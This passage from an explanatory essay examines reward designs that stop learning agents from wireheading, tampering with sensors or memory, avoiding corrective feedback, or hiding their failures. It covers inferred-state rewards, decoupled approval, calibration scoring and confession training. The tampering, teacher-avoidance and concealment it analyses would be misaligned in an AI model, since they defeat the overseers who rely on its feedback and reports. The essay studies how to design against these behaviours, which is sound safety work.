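Wanting reward would help here. A robot that worked out how to earn the most reward would see that reading the gauge is worth 1.2 and would start reading it. A robot that cared about finishing its jobs properly would do the same, if it thought of the gauge. Mistaken avoidance is therefore most likely in an agent that acts from habit without reviewing what it does, and less likely in one that plans well, whatever its goals.

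The 7-point penalty for bad readings changes this, because a robot that wants reward will then leave the gauge alone. A robot that cares only about its jobs still has a reason to read the gauge and accept the penalty, but it now gets 0.2 less reward per job when it reads than when it doesn't, so each round of training makes it slightly less likely to read. At the same learning rate, this robot would go from reading the gauge half the time to reading it one time in ten after about 660 jobs.

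## Reward designs that keep bad news worth having

The designer of the robot with the 7-point penalty could drop the penalty, or apply it to every fault whether or not the robot reads its gauge. Either change would make the reading worth 1.2 again. But dropping the penalty may leave the robot too little reason to prevent faults, and a designer who learns about faults only from the gauge can't penalize the ones nobody saw. Researchers have proposed more general designs, mostly to stop agents from wireheading, and some of these also protect against agents that merely avoid looking.

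### Scoring the inferred state

Hibbard's agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from what the model implies about the world. He took the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not whether he can see them. Watching a film replaces much of what he sees and hears, but he knows the film is make-believe, so it doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

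In one of his worked examples, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can be certain three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it expects

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$$

per step. It also has a delusion box, which could make the switch appear in any position it liked. But then it would have to guess every time and would expect only 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

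The same reasoning applies to looking away. Let b(s) be the probability that the robot assigns to a state s, and R(s) the intended reward in that state. The robot's reward is then

$$r = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s).$$

This reward varies in proportion to the robot's probabilities. The robot's average belief after a reading equals its belief before, so the news itself doesn't change its expected reward. The robot expects 9.2 if it reads the gauge and 8 if it doesn't, and the difference comes entirely from making a better decision. Rewarding the square root of the robot's confidence instead would bring back its aversion to risky news.

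Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its actions, and it has a reason to influence only what lies upstream of its reward. If a cleaning robot's reward comes from its camera image, the diagram contains this path:

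turning the camera → image → reward

If the reward comes from the inferred state, the image can affect it only by a longer path:

turning the camera → image → next action → state of the floor → reward

The second path runs through one of the robot's later actions. When every path from the image to the reward runs through such an action, the robot's only reason to influence the image is to make it more informative.

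In one example, an agent on a small grid earns points for bringing diamonds to a goal area. Both the agent and the program that computes its reward see only the agent's tile and the eight around it. Two special tiles let the agent stick pictures of diamonds or rocks over this view. If the reward is based on the view, the agent's best plan is to memorise the way to the goal area, cover all nine tiles with fake diamonds, and walk there blind. If the reward is based on the inferred state, the pictures earn the agent nothing, because the inference takes into account that the agent put them there.

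The designer still has to specify which part of the agent's model to reward. Hibbard suggests writing descriptions, for example of a particular person and his health, which the agent would match to something in its learned model. The description may match nothing, or the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter add that people may be unable to read the model, that it may change as the agent learns, and that it may not clearly separate the floor from the camera's view of the floor. If the reward were tied to "floor that looks clean", the agent would again gain by looking at a picture of a clean floor.

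In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his design needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will fail badly in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair point about bad models, but it doesn't help when the model is good and the reward is attached to the wrong part of it.

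Under this design, an agent also has a reason to observe only while it is uncertain. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by observing further. That does no harm if the model is accurate, but a robot that is wrongly certain that it is in good condition will also have no reason to check its gauge. Scoring the inferred state therefore removes a reward for avoiding bad news, but it doesn't correct an agent that avoids bad news by mistake.

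### Whose belief counts

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might try to change those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter call this *belief tampering* and compare it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users the experience of a perfect life. In their solution, the agent judges each plan by what it now believes would happen, rather than by what it would believe afterwards.

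Suppose the robot could read its gauge and then change its record of every reading to "sound". Afterwards it would expect to earn 10 from each job. But when it evaluates this plan beforehand, it predicts that it would work with an unrepaired fault a fifth of the time, so the plan is worth only 8. Keeping the true readings and repairing any fault is worth 9.2, so the robot leaves the record alone. The same reasoning applies to forgetting. In the diagram, the agent's memory can affect the reward only through its later actions, so its only reason to influence the memory is to keep it informative.

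This protection depends on planning. If a robot learns by trial and error, and a program computes its reward from what the robot believes at the time, altering the record earns 10 and keeping it accurate earns 9.2, so training will favour altering the record once the robot has tried it. Everitt and Hutter limit their claim to agents that plan with a model, and note that the question may be more subtle for agents without one. We can therefore conclude little from their argument about robots that learn their habits directly from reward.

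### Reward as evidence about a goal

A designer who can't describe the goal could let the agent infer it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. For instance, a chess program might start without a definition of which final positions count as wins and infer it from the rewards a judge gives it.

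Treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent wireheading by itself, because an agent that controls the evidence can pick a goal that is easy to satisfy. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-in-three chance that its goal is u₁, which values losing at −1, and a one-in-three chance that it is u₂, which values losing at 1. Suppose it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ fits that report, so the agent would conclude that it was supposed to lose and value the result at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, such an agent values every action at the reward it expects to observe, which makes it as prone to wireheading as an ordinary reward-seeker.

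Their restriction compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe a reward r in a state s. C(r | s) is the probability that s deserves the reward r, given the agent's present beliefs about its goal. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that could result,

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

An honest sensor passes this test, provided the designer has made the two predictions consistent. The rigged sensor fails because the agent is certain that it will observe a reward of 1 but sees only a one-in-three chance that losing deserves that reward.

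Under this restriction, the agent can't expect an action to shift its belief about the goal in a particular direction. By Bayes' rule, seeing a reward r multiplies its belief in a goal u by the probability of r if u is the goal, divided by the overall probability C(r | s). The average of this factor, over the rewards that the agent expects to observe, is

$$\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u) = \sum_r C(r\mid s,u) = 1.$$

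The first step works because B and C are equal and cancel, and an average factor of 1 leaves the average belief unchanged. The agent therefore values losing at ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓ and prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the rule with checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Someone who looked while holding up a picture of milk would break the rule.

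They also tested the agent in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor. A reward-seeking agent always picked the sensor that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. This shows that the calculation can work, but the world had only ten possible goals, and the agent only had to choose which state to be in.

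Larger systems would need a way to keep the two predictions consistent. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the beliefs about the goal from a few situations where the designer knows the sensor is accurate, but they leave open how well an approximate match would work. Their theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

The restriction stops an agent from slanting the evidence, but it doesn't make the agent collect any. Someone who never opens the fridge satisfies it too, because their average belief about the milk stays the same. The agent takes only one action, so it has no later decision that evidence could improve, and the theorem gives it no reason to look. Everitt and Hutter expect their agent to prefer better-informed beliefs, which seems likely when it has further decisions to make, but they don't prove it.

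### Agents that avoid their teachers

A simpler safeguard is to have the agent pursue its current estimate of the goal at each moment. It then gains nothing by forging a reward to give itself an easier goal later. But it may gain by not learning, because if its estimate changed, it would work towards a different goal. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might even remove its own ability to learn.

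They give an example in their later paper. In a version of the diamond grid, an expert knows whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, while a fool approves of everything. Both chase the agent to give it feedback. An agent that plans ahead in this way, using its current estimate of the goal, runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the expert's goal and then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it then runs only from the expert. Here, a safeguard against wireheading makes the agent avoid information about its own mistakes.

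As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent plan as if its estimate of the goal would never change. The agent then has no reason to run from anybody, but it also has no reason to find the expert or repair a broken feedback channel. An agent that is uncertain about its goal and expects to learn more would have a reason to do both.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* follows this approach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a game in which a person knows the goal and a machine tries to further it while inferring it from the person's actions. Some people argued that such a machine wouldn't wirehead, since it uses observations only as evidence. Tom Everitt disagreed in a forum post, *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017).

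His counterexample has two states, which we can picture as rooms. The person prefers the first room. In the second, the agent's sensors are faulty, so when the person tries to return to the first room, the agent sees an attempt to stay. The person can't choose to go from the first room to the second, so nothing they do in the first room reveals which one they prefer. The agent trusts its sensors unless it has evidence against them, so it concludes that the person prefers the second room and stays there.

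Everitt considered whether the agent should trust an estimate only after confirming it from several sources. This might help, but the agent could still get trapped in a group of rooms whose faulty sensors all agree. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that he would prefer an example where the agent sees correctly but the person acts against their own preferences. Everitt answered that drugs or propaganda could produce such a case, but he was interested in agents that mislead themselves.

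The agent in this example seems to be mainly misinformed. The sensor fault is not its reason for preferring the second room, and it would leave if it found out about the fault. It would also have a reason to check its sensors if it suspected a fault. The example still shows that treating observations as evidence is not enough, since the agent also needs to know how reliable the evidence is.

An agent that gets feedback from both the expert and the fool has to know how far to trust each. If it knows the fool approves of everything, it can ignore him, but if it trusts both equally, it may average their answers. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't learn how far to trust them just by collecting more feedback, because it never observes the true goal and so can't check the feedback against it. The designer has to specify how feedback depends on the goal, including after the agent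 has tampered with the feedback.

One proposed way to avoid part of this problem is to ask what feedback the person would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then pursues the goal implied by that feedback. Its actual behavior can't change what the feedback would have been, so it gains nothing by misleading the person. But it has to predict feedback in a situation that never occurs, which may be very difficult outside a small gridworld.

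### Feedback on a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the agent's behaviour from its feedback more directly. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then changes the probability of the rated action.

The supervisor rates how good an action would be in the current situation, counting its long-term consequences. The agent therefore doesn't have to plan ahead and can favour the action with the highest rating.

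Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for reading the gauge and 0 for pressing a button that secretly adds 10 to the next rating. If the robot always gets a rating for the action it has taken, pressing earns 10 and reading earns 1, so it learns to press. Now suppose it uses the decoupled method and currently presses half the time. The button adds 5 points on average to the rating for either action, so reading earns 6 and pressing earns 5, and the robot learns to read the gauge. A stronger button would also raise both ratings equally, so the robot would still learn to read the gauge.

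The general proof uses the actor's update rule, with the rating in place of the prediction error. Let k be the action the agent asks about, D(k) the honest rating, and c the amount that the other action adds to it. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big].$$

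The last term is a product of two averages because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second average is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase in one is offset by decreases in others. The tampering therefore does not affect the average update, although it can still make individual updates noisier.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world built to study tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still performed the task well. But the ratings came from a program that correctly took long-term consequences into account. A human supervisor might not know, for example, that a particular gauge is worth reading.

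The method would also help with the penalty for bad readings. If every bad reading takes 7 points off the next rating, whatever that rating is about, the deduction affects reading and skipping equally. The proof no longer applies if the effect depends on which action the robot asks about. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for reading and 0 for skipping, but is annoyed by each bad reading and takes 7 points off only if the next question is about reading the gauge. If the robot reads with probability p, the average rating for reading is

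$$1 - 0.2 \times 7 \times p = 1 - 1.4p.$$

Training raises p while this value is positive and lowers it while the value is negative, so the robot settles at reading the gauge about 71 per cent of the time. With ordinary feedback, reading would always average −0.4 and the robot would learn to stop. Decoupling still helps here, but it doesn't fully protect the robot from a supervisor who penalises it for bad news.

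Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering break their assumption. If the agent had replaced all of its feedback with a constant, no method could learn from it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A designer can also reward an agent for describing its own performance accurately. Ignoring a model's self-grades removes its reason to inflate them but doesn't give it a reason to make them accurate. A *proper scoring rule* provides that reason, because stating the probability you actually believe earns the best average score.

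One such rule is the Brier score. Suppose an agent has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. It loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, so its expected score is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it is highest when q = p. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of being right expects −0.24 if it says 60 per cent and −0.40 if it claims to be certain.

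Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this score to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An agent that states its confidence honestly then expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

The expected reward increases with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. It loses 1 point for a wrong answer given with full confidence and nothing for one given with zero confidence.

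Some proper scoring rules fail in this combination. With a logarithmic score, an honest agent would expect a reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is about −0.19 at p = 0.5. The agent could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and saying so, so an honest attempt would earn more only if the agent was at least about 65 per cent sure of its answer. The Brier score avoids this problem because the loss from a single answer can't exceed 1, the reward for being correct.

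Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared it with a version rewarded only for correct answers:

| | Reward for correctness only | Brier score added |
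|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Average calibration error on those datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Before any of this training, the model's calibration error on the other datasets was 0.40, so rewarding correctness alone raised the error slightly.

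The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the other version was never trained to state its confidence. A stronger comparison is with a second model trained to predict when the first would be right. This achieved errors of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to the results with the Brier score, but it required running two large models. The Brier score also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar questions, where the average gap is still large, at 0.21.

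A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can recognise its mistakes. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time and always reports 62 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score still penalises this model through the term p(1 − p), where p is its confidence. This term is largest when the model is most uncertain, and the model can reduce it by finding out more.

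Suppose the robot has to state the probability that it started the job without a fault. If it hasn't read the gauge, it states 80 per cent and has an expected score of −0.16. If it has, it can state the answer with certainty and scores 0. With a weight of w on the score and the 7-point penalty, reading the gauge is worth 7.8 and not reading it is worth 8 − 0.16w, so the robot reads the gauge if w is above 1.25.

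This works only if the designer eventually learns whether there was a fault, even when the robot didn't look. Damani and colleagues had the correct answers to all their questions. A designer with equally good information about the robot could directly penalize it for faults it didn't see. The score also lets people learn how far they can rely on each job or answer.

### Separate rewards for admissions

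Many tasks have no answer key, and the agent itself may know best what went wrong. "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions" (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a way to keep admissions from lowering the reward for a task. After answering, the model receives a request to report whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for this "confession" depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the original answer.

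The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks that could lead it to invent facts, break instructions or exploit a flawed test. When the model hid a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted the shortcoming in its confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

If an agent would lose points for reporting a failed test, a separate confession removes its reason to skip the test. In the gauge example, this is like reducing c to zero for every fault the robot admits. But the designer has to make sure that admissions don't affect the task reward. If people later used the confessions to decide which answers to penalise, the incentive to avoid finding mistakes could return.

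The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way for the model to get a good rating for its confession. A grader that sees only part of the work might accept a plausible but false account, as in the analysis by Lang and colleagues. An agent also can confess only what it knows, so the coding agents that inspected wrong code and accepted it would have had little to confess, even if they were honest.

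A reward for honesty may not encourage an agent to look for mistakes. If "I found no errors" earns full marks whether or not the agent ran a test, the agent gains nothing by running one. To change that, the grader would have to ask what the agent had checked, or sometimes check the work independently and take points off for errors the agent could have found.

### Rewarding information

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for learning, with a bonus proportional to how much an observation reduces its uncertainty. For a robot that assigns a fault a probability of 0.2, reading the exact gauge removes 0.50 units of uncertainty. Under the 7-point penalty, a bonus of 0.4 points per unit makes reading the gauge about as good as not reading it, and a larger bonus makes reading better.

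A bonus could also help the overconfident robot, which an average prediction error of −0.8 at first discourages from reading the gauge. A flat bonus of more than 0.8 points per reading would keep it reading the gauge while its estimates improved. Once it had learned that unchecked jobs are worth 8, the designer could remove the bonus, and the robot would continue because reading is worth 1.2.

Rewarding an agent for gaining information can lead it to collect information that has nothing to do with its task. Many exploration methods reward an agent for surprise. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a screen of random noise, because it will never learn to predict the next image. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (2018) by adding a television to a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. The agent then took much longer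 to learn to reach its goal.

Rewarding only lasting reductions in uncertainty about the world would avoid this particular trap. The knowledge-seeking agent is a version of the idea for worlds without randomness. But even lasting information can be useless, as a comparison of three things the robot might look at shows:

| What the robot looks at | Average surprise | Uncertainty removed | Value for the job |
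|---|---|---|---|
| Fault gauge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Screen that shows black or white at random each time | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown six-digit number painted on a wall | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for surprise would prefer the screen to its gauge. One rewarded for reducing uncertainty would ignore the screen but be strongly drawn to the number on the wall, and then to any other numbers it could find.

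The designer could limit the bonus to information about faults, but then the robot might create uncertainty to remove it. The gauge is most informative when the chance of a fault is 50 per cent. If the robot could raise its fault rate from 20 to 50 per cent, each reading would remove 0.69 units of uncertainty instead of 0.50. It would earn 1.2 points less from the job, so raising the fault rate would increase its total reward if the bonus was more than about 6 points per unit. A small bonus limited to relevant information therefore seems safer than a large general one, though the designer has to know in advance which information is relevant.

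### Training perception on accuracy alone

Alexander's argument about lions suggests a further design, in which reward trains an agent's behaviour but not its perception. The part of the robot that interprets the gauge would train only on whether its interpretation was correct, so a bad reading could never teach it to see a good one instead. In a neural network, a designer can do this by stopping the reward's training signal from changing the part that handles perception.

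This design protects how the robot interprets an observation, but not its choice to observe. Reward still controls where the robot points its camera, and the perception system can learn only from what the camera records. If the robot rarely looks at its gauge, it may get worse at reading it, even if its training is unbiased. The design therefore also needs a reward that doesn't punish looking.

A policy can also exploit a model's errors when nobody trained the model to be optimistic. Suppose ten plans are each worth 8 points, and the model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by 1 point. At least one plan will almost certainly look worth 9, and the robot will choose it. Everitt and Hutter discuss a similar problem, called cheating the world model, in which an agent finds plans that do well in its learned model but not in reality.

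They consider this less dangerous than other forms of tampering because it usually makes the agent ineffective. That is less reassuring for information avoidance, since an ineffective robot that expects to do well may see no reason to check itself. The robot can correct the model by trying its plans and observing the results, but only if it observes the failures too. The designer may have to require some checks that the robot wouldn't choose itself.
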